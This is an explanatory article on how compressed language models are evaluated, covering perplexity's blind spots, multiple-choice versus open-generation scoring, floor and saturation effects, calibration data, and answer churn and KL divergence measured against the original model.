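# Evaluating compressed language models: metric sensitivity, floor effects and the choice of calibration data

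## What is a compressed language model, and how is it scored?

A compressed language model is a copy of an existing language model, changed so that it takes up less memory or runs faster. Engineers make one by deleting some of the numbers inside the original model (papers often call it the dense model) or by storing those numbers less precisely, usually without training the model again. The copy is nearly always somewhat worse than the original, and it is hard to measure how much worse. Researchers score compressed models by how well they predict ordinary text, by whether they rank a right answer above wrong ones, or by whether they can write the right answer unaided. The same compressed model can do almost as well as the original on one of these measures and much worse on another.

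### Tokens, weights, layers and activations

Language models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, has a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens. Given some text, the model computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. To generate text, software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

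The computation runs through a stack of layers, often several dozen, which papers also call transformer blocks. A layer mostly multiplies a list of numbers by a large table of numbers. The entries in the table are the weights, which are set during training and then stay the same whatever the model reads. The numbers that pass through the layers are the activations, and they change with every text. For example, multiplying activations of 4 and 1 by weights of 0.5 and 3 gives 0.5 × 4 + 3 × 1 = 5. The "8B" in a model's name means it has about eight billion weights.

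All those weights have to be held in memory. A GPT model with 175 billion of them needs 325 GB of graphics-processor memory to load, which means at least five 80 GB chips, according to *Compressing LLMs* (Jaiswal, Gan and colleagues, 2023). Size also slows the model down, because the chip must fetch the weights from memory again for each new token. *Compression Trinity* (Mozaffari, 2026) explains that this fetching limits speed during generation more than the arithmetic does. Reducing the number of bytes to fetch therefore tends to make the model generate text faster.

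### Pruning and quantization

Pruning removes weights, usually by setting them to zero. A model's sparsity is the share of its weights that are zero. In unstructured pruning, the zeros can be anywhere. In 2:4 pruning, two of every four neighbouring weights must be zero, so sparsity is always 50%.

At the same sparsity, 2:4 pruning can remove more important weights than unstructured pruning does. Suppose eight neighbouring weights are 0.9, 0.7, 0.8, 0.6, 0.1, 0.05, 0.02 and 0.3, and an engineer wants to delete the smallest half. Unstructured pruning deletes the last four. The 2:4 rule requires two deletions in each group of four, so it deletes 0.7 and 0.6 but keeps 0.1 and 0.3.

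Engineers accept this because recent NVIDIA chips can skip the zeros when they come in the 2:4 pattern. *Accelerating Sparse Deep Neural Networks* (2021), NVIDIA's account of the design, reports nearly double the speed on large matrix multiplications. Scattered zeros don't give this speedup. In *UNICOMP* (2026), von Rad, Cao and Geiger timed Meta's Llama-3.1-8B at 41,498 tokens a second unpruned, 42,337 at 50% unstructured sparsity and 71,194 with the 2:4 pattern. All three versions took 14.96 GB on disk, because a zero in an ordinary file takes up as much room as any other number.

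A third kind of pruning removes whole layers. The result is an ordinary model with fewer layers, and it needs no special chip. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) removed 25% of the layers in their main experiments. They either dropped the layers whose output most resembles their input, on the theory that such layers do little, or cut layers from the end of the stack.

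Quantization keeps every weight but writes it in fewer bits. Sixteen bits can distinguish 65,536 values, and four bits only 16, so each weight has to move to the nearest point on a coarse grid. If the grid runs in steps of 0.1, a weight of 0.37 becomes 0.4. Some schemes round the activations too. With the two common methods GPTQ and AWQ, von Rad and colleagues shrank the same Llama model from 14.96 GB to 5.40 GB at four bits. (The saving falls short of fourfold mainly because these methods usually leave the tables at the two ends of the model, which convert tokens to numbers and back, at 16 bits.)

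Rounding all the weights to 4 bits lowers accuracy less than deleting half of them, at least at these settings. Mozaffari gives an average accuracy of 54.61% for the original LLaMA-2-7B and 53.63% after 4-bit quantization. The best of five 2:4 pruning methods reached only 48.62%, even though in theory it compresses the weights twofold, compared with fourfold for quantization.

### The calibration set

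Pruning by size alone, as in the example above, works poorly because a small weight may multiply a very large activation and so contribute a lot to the result. To find out which weights matter, engineers run a small sample of text, called the calibration set, through the model and record the activations. They use this set both to help choose which weights to prune and to set the rounding grid in quantization (*Preserving LLM Capabilities through Calibration Data Curation*, 2025).

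Calibration data usually consists of 128 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or 262,144 tokens in total (about 200,000 English words). *On the Impact of Calibration Data in Post-training Quantization and Pruning* (Williams and Aletras, 2023) describes the common practice of drawing these sequences at random from web text or from the kind of text the model was trained on. The source is called the calibration corpus, and each random sample from it is a calibration draw. The standard corpus is C4, a cleaned-up crawl of the web.

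Compression then looks for weights that need less memory or computation but keep each layer's output on this text as close as possible to the original. *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2023) presents Wanda, a pruning method that uses the activations only to decide which weights to delete. The older SparseGPT also adjusts the remaining weights. In both methods, a text sample far smaller than the training data helps determine which weights are kept.

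Calibration sets are unrelated to the other sense of "calibration" in machine learning, in which a model is well calibrated if the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time.

### One question, scored three ways

*The Benchmark Illusion* (Wen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tests Qwen3-8B before and after pruning. One of the test questions is "When were the Azores discovered?" The original model answered "Around 1427", which matches the reference answer exactly.

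To score the model by **perplexity**, a researcher needs no question, only a passage containing the fact, such as "Portuguese sailors discovered the Azores around 1427." Software feeds in the passage and notes, at each position, the probability that the model gave to the token that actually comes next. For a passage of N tokens,

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})\right)$$

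If a three-token passage gets probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the perplexity is 4, which means the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower is better, and a perplexity of 1 would mean the model gave every correct token a probability of 1. A wrong prediction doesn't affect later ones, because the software supplies the true text up to each point. All tokens count equally, so those in the date count no more than those in "Portuguese sailors".

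Compression papers mostly report perplexity on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, as Sun and colleagues do. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, warn against comparing perplexity across models that split text into tokens differently. A compressed model normally splits text the same way as the original, so this problem rarely arises within one family. Differences in chunk length can still affect comparisons. Long documents go through the model in chunks, and the first tokens of each chunk are hard to predict because they have little context. Two papers that use different chunk lengths can therefore correctly report different perplexities for the same model.

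**Multiple-choice scoring** supplies the answer along with some wrong ones. For each option the software adds up the log-probabilities of its tokens, given the question:

$$\log P(\text{option} \mid \text{question}) = \sum_{j} \log p(a_j \mid \text{question}, a_1,\dots,a_{j-1})$$

The option with the highest total log-probability counts as the model's choice, and the model doesn't write an answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the correct answer, "Around 1427", gets −4.1 and three other dates get −4.6, −5.0 and −6.3. The model gets full marks for this question. But a log-probability of −4.1 is a probability of 1.7%, and the four options together account for under 4%, so if the model had written its own answer, it would almost certainly have been none of the four.

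This procedure can be run in several ways. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a format in which the model sees only the question and the software scores the full text of each answer from one in which the prompt lists the answers and the software scores only the letters A to D. Long answers add up more negative terms, so some researchers divide the score by length, which can change which answer scores highest. The format can affect results more than compression does. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Biderman and colleagues measured 50.1% for the uncompressed Mistral-7B with full answers and 72.4% with letters. GPT-NeoX-20B did better with full answers, scoring 38.0% against 26.6% with letters. Comparing an original model with a compressed one is therefore of little use unless both were tested in the same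 format.

In **open generation**, the model gets only the question. The software usually takes the most probable token at every step, which is called greedy decoding, and the resulting text then has to be marked correct or incorrect. After Wanda pruning removed half of its weights, Qwen3-8B answered one question with "the 15th century", which Wen and colleagues count as a failure. The same pruned model still picked "Around 1427" under multiple-choice scoring, and the first token of that answer still ranked third among the model's possible next tokens.

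The example is good but slightly awkward, because 1427 is in the fifteenth century, so the pruned model's answer had become vaguer but not wrong. This difficulty is inherent in grading free text. Biderman and colleagues call it the "Key Problem": one idea can be expressed in many ways, and the best automatic tools for recognising them are language models themselves. Rules that search the output for an answer can also fail, since a model may be able to produce the right date but present it in a form the rule misses. An open-generation score therefore depends on both what the model can produce and how strict the grader was. It is still much the closest of the three to what happens when a person types a question into a chatbot.

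### Chance, retention, floor and saturation

The scores below, from von Rad and colleagues, are for Llama-3.1-8B on two tests. MMLU has exam questions with four options each, and GSM8K has school mathematics problems for which the model writes out a solution.

| Version of the model | MMLU (%) | GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.38 | 76.80 |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | 61.36 | 71.57 |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 61.22 | 73.31 |
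| Wanda, 50% unstructured | 40.59 | 19.48 |
| Wanda, 2:4 | 27.57 | 4.40 |

Retention is the compressed model's score divided by the original's. On MMLU, the 2:4 model scores 27.57% and the original 61.38%, so retention is 45%. Random guessing among four options scores 25% on average, so the 2:4 model is less than three points above chance. Plain retention, which compression papers often report, therefore overstates how much of the original's ability remains. Qian and colleagues describe a rescaling that avoids this problem by setting chance to zero.

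At 27.57% the model is close to the test's floor, so deleting many more weights could barely lower its score further. GSM8K has no answer options to guess from, so its floor is zero, and the 4.40% in the last row is close to that.

The 4-bit models have the opposite problem on MMLU, called saturation. Both score within 0.2 points of the original model, so the test cannot distinguish them from it or from each other. Saturation depends on the test as much as on the models, since on GSM8K the same two models score 3.5 and 5.2 points below the original.

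### Choosing a method and reassuring a user

Engineers use these scores to choose between compression methods, so they need a test on which the methods score differently and the scores are well above the floor and well below saturation. Users want to know that a compressed model has lost little, so they need tests that resemble their own work, and they need to decide beforehand how much loss is tolerable. Jaiswal and colleagues, for instance, call a compressed model "matching" if it loses no more than 5% of the original's performance on a task.

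Sun and colleagues' results for LLaMA-2-7B at 50% unstructured sparsity show how far the two uses can diverge. The original model averaged 59.71% over seven tasks. Pruning by weight size alone reduced the average to 51.14%, while Wanda and SparseGPT each scored 56.24%. An engineer can therefore rule out pruning by weight size and choose between the other two on cost or speed. The results give a user little reassurance, because even the two better methods lose just under 6% of the original score, slightly more than the 5% tolerance, and all seven tasks only test choosing among listed options.

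The 70-billion-weight version of the same model averaged 67.28% after compression with SparseGPT, against 67.08% for the original. Wen and colleagues observe that developers often rely on multiple-choice results of this kind to show that a compressed model still works. This result is a fair reason to try SparseGPT on a large model, but it is very little evidence that the compressed model can still write a correct answer, because no task in the average required writing one.

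## Why can perplexity stay low while abilities are lost?

Perplexity counts all tokens equally, and most tokens in ordinary prose are common words, word endings and punctuation, which a model can predict without any knowledge of the subject. Tokens that carry a name, a date or a number make up a small part of the average. A compressed model can therefore lose many facts while its perplexity hardly changes.

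### Dilution and cancellation

Without its logarithms, the perplexity formula becomes

$$\text{perplexity} = (p_1\, p_2 \cdots p_N)^{-1/N}$$

where $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the i-th token of the text. Only the product of the probabilities matters, and two weaknesses follow from that.

The first is dilution. Suppose that a share f of the tokens carry facts, that compression lowers the probability of each one from p to q, and that every other token stays the same. Then

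$$\text{new perplexity} = \text{old perplexity} \times \left(\frac{p}{q}\right)^{f}$$

If 2% of tokens carry facts and compression lowers their probability from 0.9 to 0.1, perplexity is multiplied by 9 to the power 0.02, or 1.045. A perplexity of 6.0 becomes 6.27, yet the compressed model would get most of the facts wrong where the original would get most of them right. Perplexity would also rise to 6.27 if every token became about 4% less likely, which would change very few answers.

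Researchers who prune models accept much larger rises in perplexity than this. In *Beyond Size*, Das, Ranjan and colleagues (2023) measured LLaMA-2-7B's perplexity on WikiText at 5.47 before pruning and 6.92 after using Wanda to remove half the weights. That 27% rise is more than five times the rise from the imaginary loss of facts. But that comparison assumes that 2% of tokens carry facts. If 10% did, perplexity would go from 6.0 to about 7.5, which would be hard to miss.

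The second weakness is that a gain on an unimportant token can cancel out a loss on an important one. Suppose the original model gives two tokens in the test text probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the compressed model gives them 0.4 each. Both products are 0.16, so both perplexities are 2.5. Under greedy decoding, the original model is certain to produce the first token, because no other token can have a probability above 0.2. The compressed model might not, because a wrong token could have a probability as high as 0.6.

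Two models can have the same perplexity while assigning different probabilities to every token, because higher probabilities on some tokens can cancel out lower ones on others. A lower perplexity therefore doesn't show that a pruned model's probabilities have stayed close to the original's, although *POP* (2026), a pruning paper, justifies its perplexity table by claiming that it does.

### LLM-KICK: lost facts behind a flat curve

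Jaiswal and colleagues made this criticism prominent in 2023. They combined existing tests into a benchmark called LLM-KICK and ran it on Vicuna, a family of chatbots made by training LLaMA further on user conversations. They pruned the models with SparseGPT, Wanda or magnitude pruning, which uses only weight size, and quantized them with GPTQ. They plotted perplexity for the models with 7, 13 and 33 billion weights and found no significant variation up to 45–60% sparsity.

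The factual test was FreebaseQA, a set of trivia questions such as which Shakespeare play lies behind the film *10 Things I Hate About You*. The model has to write the answer, whereas in MMLU it only has to give a letter. These are the scores for Vicuna-7B, in per cent:

| Sparsity | FreebaseQA, magnitude | FreebaseQA, SparseGPT | FreebaseQA, Wanda | MMLU, Wanda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 65.4 | 65.4 | 65.4 | 47.1 |
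| 10% | 61.7 | 63.8 | 63.3 | 46.9 |
| 20% | 66.5 | 62.4 | 65.2 | 46.0 |
| 30% | 60.8 | 58.5 | 61.2 | 45.5 |
| 40% | 42.1 | 55.5 | 58.2 | 42.5 |
| 50% | 14.0 | 42.9 | 44.7 | 38.6 |

When pruned with Wanda to 50% sparsity, the level at which pruning papers usually compare methods, the model lost 32% of its factual score and 18% of its MMLU score. With 2:4 and similar sparsity patterns, the loss in factual score reached 50% or more.

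The paper also claims that pruning fails at "trivial" sparsities of 25–30%, but the evidence for this is weaker. At 30%, Wanda lost 6% of the original score, just outside the paper's 5% tolerance. The scores also fluctuate by about that much. Magnitude pruning scored higher at 20% sparsity than at 10% or with no pruning.

Vicuna-7B's perplexity may not have been "flat" after pruning. Das and colleagues measured the perplexity of the original LLaMA-7B, a close relative, at 5.68 unpruned, 7.26 after Wanda at 50% and 17.29 after magnitude pruning. The 28% rise with Wanda is noticeable, but it looks small on a chart that also includes 17.29. If Vicuna-7B behaves similarly, its perplexity did rise, but nobody could have worked out from the size of the rise that the model had lost about a third of its trivia score.

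The models lost much less when they didn't need to remember the answer. When Jaiswal and colleagues included relevant documents in the prompt with trivia questions, Vicuna-7B stayed within 5% of the original model's performance up to about 40% sparsity, and Vicuna-13B up to about 50%. Summaries of news stories also held up well. So this kind of damage matters less for a chatbot that answers from supplied documents than for one that answers from memory.

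Quantization did better than pruning, but 8-bit GPTQ lowered the FreebaseQA score from 65.4% to 60.1% while MMLU stayed at 47.1%. Because the scores in the table fluctuate, the drop at 8 bits is less certain than the drop at 50% sparsity.

### Different text at the same perplexity

Cancellation is arithmetically possible, but it could have been rare in practice. In *Divergent Token Metrics*, Deiseroth, Meuer and colleagues (2023) looked for a measure that would detect small changes in what a model writes. Their main metric is the first divergent token. The original model continues a prompt by greedy decoding. The researchers then feed that continuation to the compressed model and count the tokens before its top choice differs. Like perplexity, this takes a single pass through the compressed model.

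They tested it on a Llama-2 model by deleting 0.1% of the weights in one component (a weight table inside a layer) at a time. They deleted either the smallest weights or weights chosen at random, and random deletion ought to do more harm. Over 1,000 trials, the first divergent token distinguished the two conditions, while perplexity did no better than guessing.

The same paper proves that, for any text, two sets of next-token predictions can have arbitrarily close perplexities and still differ in their top choice at every position. The proof makes the top two tokens almost tied at every position, then makes the second slightly more likely than the first. This change barely affects perplexity, but it makes greedy decoding choose the other token. No real model has a near-tie at every position, so the theorem describes an extreme case. However, a single near-tie can be enough to change the rest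 of the output, because each later token depends on the ones already chosen.

This happens in an ordinary 8-bit version of Llama-2-7B, made with a method called LLM.int8(). Its perplexity went from 5.472 to 5.505 and its average score on standard tests from 50.79% to 50.81%, but its text diverged from the original model's after 36 tokens on average. Given a prompt about a church in Galveston, Texas, the original model wrote that the church was built in the Gothic Revival style, while the 8-bit model wrote that it had first stood on another street and was moved in 1892.

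A divergence is not necessarily an error. Where the two models diverge, the real article says that the church was dedicated in April 1860, so neither model was reproducing it. The first divergent token and KL divergence, which compares the two models' full probability distributions, both measure distance from the original model rather than quality. The deletion experiment removed only 0.1% of one component, far less than anyone prunes in practice, so it shows how small a difference perplexity can detect but has little bearing on comparisons at 50%.

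Deiseroth and colleagues also found a partial repair, which is to compute the compressed model's perplexity on text that the original model wrote. A token with a probability above one half is always the top choice, so every token on which the compressed model diverges adds at least log 2 to the total loss. Over a continuation of N tokens this gives

$$\text{number of divergent tokens} \le \frac{N \log(\text{perplexity})}{\log 2}$$

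If a compressed model's perplexity is 1.1 over 100 tokens of the original model's own text, at most 13 of those tokens can diverge. Perplexity on WikiText does not set this limit. The researchers compared three ways of choosing 16 components of Llama-2-7B to store in four bits. The resulting model matched the original's output for an average of 45 tokens when they chose by ordinary perplexity, 137 when they chose by perplexity on the original's own text, and 205 when they chose by the first divergent token.

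### Which abilities perplexity tracks

*Damage Predicts Recovery* (Ye, Hazra and colleagues, September 2026) suggests that the criticism holds for some tasks but not others. The researchers compressed Llama-3.1-8B in six ways and tested it on financial tasks. The original model had a WikiText perplexity of 7.22 and averaged 65.4% on classification, such as judging a sentence's sentiment, and 62.7% on mostly numerical question answering. The table gives the points lost. RTN is plain rounding to four bits without calibration text, and SmoothQuant stores both weights and activations in eight bits.

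| Version | WikiText perplexity | Classification loss | Numerical loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothQuant, 8-bit | 7.33 | −0.2 | 0.8 |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | 7.49 | 0.7 | 5.5 |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 7.62 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| RTN, 4-bit | 7.96 | 3.7 | 5.1 |
| SparseGPT, 50% unstructured | 9.57 | 13.6 | 18.3 |
| Wanda, 4:8 | 18.17 | 18.9 | 40.8 |

Ranking the six methods by perplexity gives the right order for classification but misplaces GPTQ for numerical questions. GPTQ has a better perplexity than AWQ, but it lost more than three times as many points on these questions and scored lower on all four tests in the group. Someone who used perplexity to choose between these two methods, the most common at 4 bits, for a finance application would therefore have picked the wrong one. Perplexity also misorders GPTQ and RTN, but the difference is only 0.4 points and could easily be chance. The failure is real but narrow,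 and perplexity still clearly separates quantization from pruning.

The choice of test text may have helped GPTQ here. Ye and colleagues used WikiText as the calibration corpus for this table and measured perplexity on other WikiText articles. GPTQ adjusts weights to reproduce the model's behaviour on the calibration text, whereas AWQ uses that text only to set scaling factors. (The paper's main subject is what happens when the calibration text comes from financial tasks.)

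Perplexity is also a single number, so it can't show which abilities a model has lost. After it was pruned with SparseGPT, the model had a perplexity of 9.57. Its accuracy on FinQA, a test of calculations from financial reports, had dropped from 43.9% to 24.9%, while its score for judging sentiment had fallen only from 79.0 to 77.7.

The two groups of tasks differ in how they were tested as well as in subject. Ye and colleagues scored classification from the probabilities of the labels, which is close to what perplexity measures, but for the numerical questions the model had to write out its answer, with a limit of 2,048 tokens. In the worst pruned configuration, about 45% of answers reached that limit, mostly with repeated or wandering reasoning. Perplexity doesn't measure a failure to stop, because the software supplies the correct preceding text at every step. The study therefore can't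 show how much of the numerical loss comes from arithmetic and how much from having to write at length.

Even among tests with listed options, the correlation between perplexity and accuracy varies. In *Predicting LLM Compression Degradation from Spectral Statistics*, Xu (2026) compressed Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models by low-rank approximation, which replaces a large weight matrix with the product of two thinner ones. The correlation was 0.77 on HellaSwag, where the model picks the likeliest ending for a passage, and 0.75 on PIQA, which tests everyday physical sense. It was 0.45 on WinoGrande, whose designers removed questions that could be answered from surface word patterns, and 0.20 on BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions.

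Xu's explanation is that accuracy depends on which option the model ranks highest, while perplexity depends on how much probability it assigns to the text. If compression makes all four endings in a question half as likely, perplexity gets worse but accuracy doesn't change. Recognizing fluent text helps models score well on HellaSwag, so accuracy on that test and perplexity tend to get worse together. This explanation is plausible, but six tests are a small basis for a rule about test design.

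Perplexity tracks vocabulary loss even less closely. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) tests whether eight small quantized models, with 0.5 to 7 billion weights, can still define rare words. Two models with the same perplexity signal differed twelvefold in the share of definitions they lost, and the worse one lost 43.6%. Perplexity also gave false alarms. Qwen2.5-7B's perplexity rose 45%, from 7.71 to 11.16, even though its definitions held up. Perplexity did clearly flag the builds that were too broken to use.

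### What perplexity does well

Almost every compression paper still reports perplexity, partly because it is easy to measure. It needs a few hundred thousand tokens of plain text and one pass through the model, with no questions to write or answers to grade. Perplexity is also continuous, so it rises if the probability of a correct token falls from 0.60 to 0.55, while a multiple-choice score changes only when a wrong option overtakes the right one.

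Das and colleagues call perplexity "stable and reliable" and the usual multiple-choice tests "relatively noisy", and their own results support this. They pruned LLaMA-2-7B to 50% with their own method five times, using a new calibration draw each time, and got perplexities of 6.86, 6.87, 6.89, 6.86 and 6.87. The range is 0.03, half the 0.06 gap between their method and Wanda.

Perplexity also ranked pruning methods well. Das and colleagues report perplexity and average accuracy on six multiple-choice tasks for four LLaMA models, each pruned to 50% unstructured sparsity with four different methods. The two measures rank the methods in the same order for all four models. Some of the accuracy gaps are under 0.2 points, too small to mean much individually, but four matching orders are hard to attribute to chance. When the goal is multiple-choice accuracy at this sparsity, using perplexity to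 pick a pruning method leads to the same choice with much less work.

Below that level, pruning methods often differ little. Jaiswal and colleagues criticize perplexity for being nearly the same for magnitude pruning as for more elaborate methods up to about 30% sparsity. But their own FreebaseQA scores at 30% are also close, between 58.5% and 61.2% with magnitude pruning in the middle, so in this case the similar perplexities reflected roughly similar performance.

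Under heavier damage, perplexity and factual recall worsen together. In *LLMs can Compress LLMs*, Kodathala and Vunnam (2026) repeated part of the LLM-KICK protocol on Qwen3-8B. The unpruned model had a perplexity of 9.72 and scored 50.6% on FreebaseQA. Magnitude pruning in a 4:8 pattern raised perplexity to 60.67 and cut the score to 1.3%. Their own, gentler method, at about the same sparsity, gave a perplexity of 19.06 and a score of 25.2%. In both cases the rise in perplexity was large enough to reveal the damage. Kodathala and Vunnam endorse LLM-KICK's criticism of perplexity in their introduction, yet their own procedure undoes any pruning step that raises perplexity by more than 15%, which is a sensible use of the metric as a quick check for gross damage.

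Perplexity also has no chance floor. A model that gave every token the same probability would have a perplexity equal to its vocabulary size, and one that gives the correct tokens very low probabilities can have a far higher perplexity. *Prune, Update and Trim* (2026) reports that, for Qwen3-14B at 90% and 99% sparsity, the method with the best average accuracy on multiple-choice tests had infinite perplexity. The paper attributes that accuracy to lucky guessing.

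Because perplexity has no floor, it can also show large differences between models that are all useless. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) compares ways of removing layers from Gemma-3-12B and finds that the gap between them widens as pruning gets heavier. At a pruning ratio of 0.375, one method has a perplexity of about 2,330 and another about 6.8 trillion, compared with 10.18 for the unpruned model. The first is better in some sense, but both perplexities are so far above the original that neither pruned model is of any use.

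### The effect of the test text

A perplexity score measures a model on one kind of text, and changing the text can reverse the conclusion. Jha (2026), in *Half the Experts, All the Code*, pruned half the experts from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Experts are parallel blocks of weights within each layer, and the model sends each token through only a few of them. Jha removed the experts that mattered least on a calibration set of mostly programming material. Perplexity rose by 2.1% on code, from 5.38 to 5.49, and by 131% on general chat, from 5.20 to 12.00.

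Both figures are accurate for the text they were measured on. On HumanEval+, a set of 164 Python problems graded by running the model's code, the pruned model scored 89.6% and the original 89.0%. A researcher who had measured only chat would have rejected a model that had kept its coding ability.

Formatting can affect perplexity even more than subject does. Chat models use a template, a set of markers showing where each speaker's turn begins and ends. Jha measured the unpruned Gemma-4-26B-A4B on the same held-out samples with and without its template and got perplexities of 170.8 and 12.2. The model worked well, solving 92.7% of the HumanEval+ problems. Formatting alone caused the fourteenfold difference, so comparing two models' perplexities would be worthless if their inputs were formatted differently.

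Perplexity can stay low while abilities are lost even when it is measured on the relevant kind of text. As a control, Jha deleted a random half of the Qwen model's experts. The model's perplexity on code improved from 5.38 to 4.82, but its score on HumanEval+ fell from 89.0% to 31.1%. Jha suggests that a random half of the experts roughly preserves the average prediction for the next token, and that errors build up only when the model has to continue from its own output, where it falls into repetition. The study doesn't test this explanation directly. The effect also depends on the model. In Gemma, random deletion raised perplexity from 12.2 to 33.9 and left the model solving 9.1% of the problems, so perplexity did reflect the damage.

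## Can a compressed model keep its score and still change its answers?

Yes. Accuracy depends on how many answers are right, not on which ones, so a compressed model can lose some right answers, gain others and end up with almost the same score. Suppose an original model and its compressed copy both take a test of 1,000 items, with these invented results:

| | Compressed right | Compressed wrong | Total |
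|---|---|---|---|
| Original right | 610 | 90 | 700 |
| Original wrong | 85 | 215 | 300 |
| Total | 695 | 305 | 1,000 |

A flip is an item that changes from right to wrong or from wrong to right after compression. Here, 90 of the 1,000 items flip from right to wrong and 85 flip from wrong to right. Accuracy therefore changes by (85 − 90)/1,000, from 70.0% to 69.5%. Churn, the share of items that flip, is (85 + 90)/1,000, or 17.5%.

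The two accuracies alone don't determine churn, the share of items that only one of the models gets right. If the models score 70.0% and 69.5% on 1,000 items, they could both be right on anywhere from 395 to 695 items, so churn could be anywhere from 0.5% to 60.5%. Calculating it requires both models' item-by-item results.

### Flip rates behind steady scores

Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, proposed flips as a standard measure for compressed language models. They applied six quantization schemes to chat versions of Llama-2 and Yi with 6 to 70 billion weights. They also tried three other methods on fewer models: Wanda, dropping the last layers, and SliceGPT, which deletes rows and columns from the weight matrices. The table gives their MMLU results for two Llama-2 models, which scored 47.2% and 63.2% before compression. Bitsandbytes, which appears in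 some rows, is a software library that includes the LLM.int8() method.

| Scheme | 7B: net change (points) | 7B: churn (%) | 70B: net change (points) | 70B: churn (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTQ, 8-bit | +0.08 | 0.60 | −0.01 | 0.26 |
| bitsandbytes, 8-bit | −0.30 | 4.15 | −0.55 | 3.32 |
| SmoothQuant, 8-bit | −2.36 | 13.62 | −0.24 | 3.73 |
| AWQ, 4-bit | −0.62 | 7.50 | −0.76 | 4.05 |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | −0.58 | 8.26 | −0.45 | 4.26 |
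| bitsandbytes, 4-bit | −1.51 | 10.65 | −0.78 | 5.65 |

All six compressed versions of the larger model scored within 0.8 points of the original, but their churn varied more than twentyfold. Only 8-bit GPTQ left the answers almost unchanged. Pruning had a similar effect. As Wanda removed more of Llama-2-13B's weights, churn rose steadily while accuracy barely changed.

Churn was higher when the model had to write out a solution. On GSM8K, an 8-bit version of Cohere's Command R+ scored 69.5%, the same as the original, with churn of 12.4%. The test has 1,319 problems, so 82 answers changed from right to wrong and 82 from wrong to right.

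These figures exclude items on which a model changes from one wrong answer to another. Including them would raise the MMLU figures by about 43%.

### Why gains nearly match losses

One would expect a compressed model to lose more right answers than it gains. On a four-option test, any change to a right answer makes it wrong, but only one of the three possible changes to a wrong answer makes it right.

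Dutta and colleagues explain the balance by the top margin, the gap in probability between a model's first and second choices. On MMLU, the 70-billion-weight Llama-2 model had an average margin of 0.758 on questions it got right and 0.434 on questions it got wrong. Compression changes all the probabilities a little, and a small change is more likely to swap the top two choices when the margin is narrow, so wrong answers change more often.

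The original model got 63.2% of questions right. In its 4-bit bitsandbytes version, 5.0% of those right answers and 13.2% of the wrong ones changed. As a share of all questions, 3.2% went from right to wrong, and another 4.9% were wrong answers that changed. About half of these became right, a gain of 2.4% of all questions. Random switching would be expected to correct only one in three. The actual rate was higher, presumably because the right option was often the model's second choice.

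Some of the lost correct answers must therefore have been lucky guesses, so a flip from right to wrong doesn't always mean that the model has lost knowledge.

### KL divergence

Counting flips requires questions with known answers. KL divergence needs only text, because it compares the probabilities that the two models give to every possible next token:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_{v}P(v)\,\log\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

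Here P(v) is the original model's probability for token v, and Q(v) is the compressed model's. Suppose the original gives three tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If the compressed model gives them 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the divergence is 0.023. If it gives them 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, its top choice changes and the divergence is 0.208. Researchers usually report the average divergence over many positions in a text.

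KL divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and positive otherwise, so differences at separate tokens can't cancel out as they can in perplexity. Dutta and colleagues recommend reporting KL divergence and flips alongside accuracy for this reason. They also argue that a compressed model is supposed to replace a particular model, so its distance from that model matters as well as its ability. Across their models and schemes, the rank correlation between KL divergence and churn on MMLU was 0.98.

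KL divergence is harder to interpret than churn. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, compared 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 models with their originals. The share of positions where the top token changed grew roughly as the square root of the KL divergence, so halving the divergence removes only about 30% of the changed tokens. The square root arises because a small disturbance shifts the gap between the top two tokens in proportion to its size but raises KL divergence in proportion to the square of its size.

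KL divergence is even less reliable for comparing results between papers. Felicio looked at pairs of compressed copies whose rates of changed tokens differed by at least 10%. When both copies came from the same model and were measured on the same text, ranking them by KL divergence gave the wrong order 0.2% of the time. The error rate rose to 10.8% when the models and texts differed. For those pairs, ranking by total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, gave the wrong order 1.3% of the time.

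Software can add errors of its own. According to *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (2026), the standard function for computing KL divergence in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, understated the average divergence of two nearly unchanged 8-bit models by 19.0% and 4.4%. The error is worst for models close to the original, where people most need an accurate figure.

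### Churn in the public record

*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) collected published item-by-item results for 1,707 combinations of a compressed model and a task. The original models had between 1.3 and 405 billion weights. Median churn was 12.0%, about five times the median net change of 2.2 points. In 145 combinations the compressed model had exactly the same accuracy as the original, but 128 of these still contained flips. The most extreme was a GPTQ version of a 7-billion-weight model, which lost 34 correct answers and gained 34 others on an MMLU subject with 198 questions.

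The collection isn't a representative sample of compressed models. Of the 1,707 combinations, 1,398 come from community quantizations of 2023-era models, included only because someone submitted both the original and the compressed version to a public leaderboard. The other 309 come from releases by one vendor, Red Hat's Neural Magic, which also ran the tests. Median churn was lower for the vendor's models (4.8% against 13.7%), but the ratio of churn to net change was about 5.2 in both groups.

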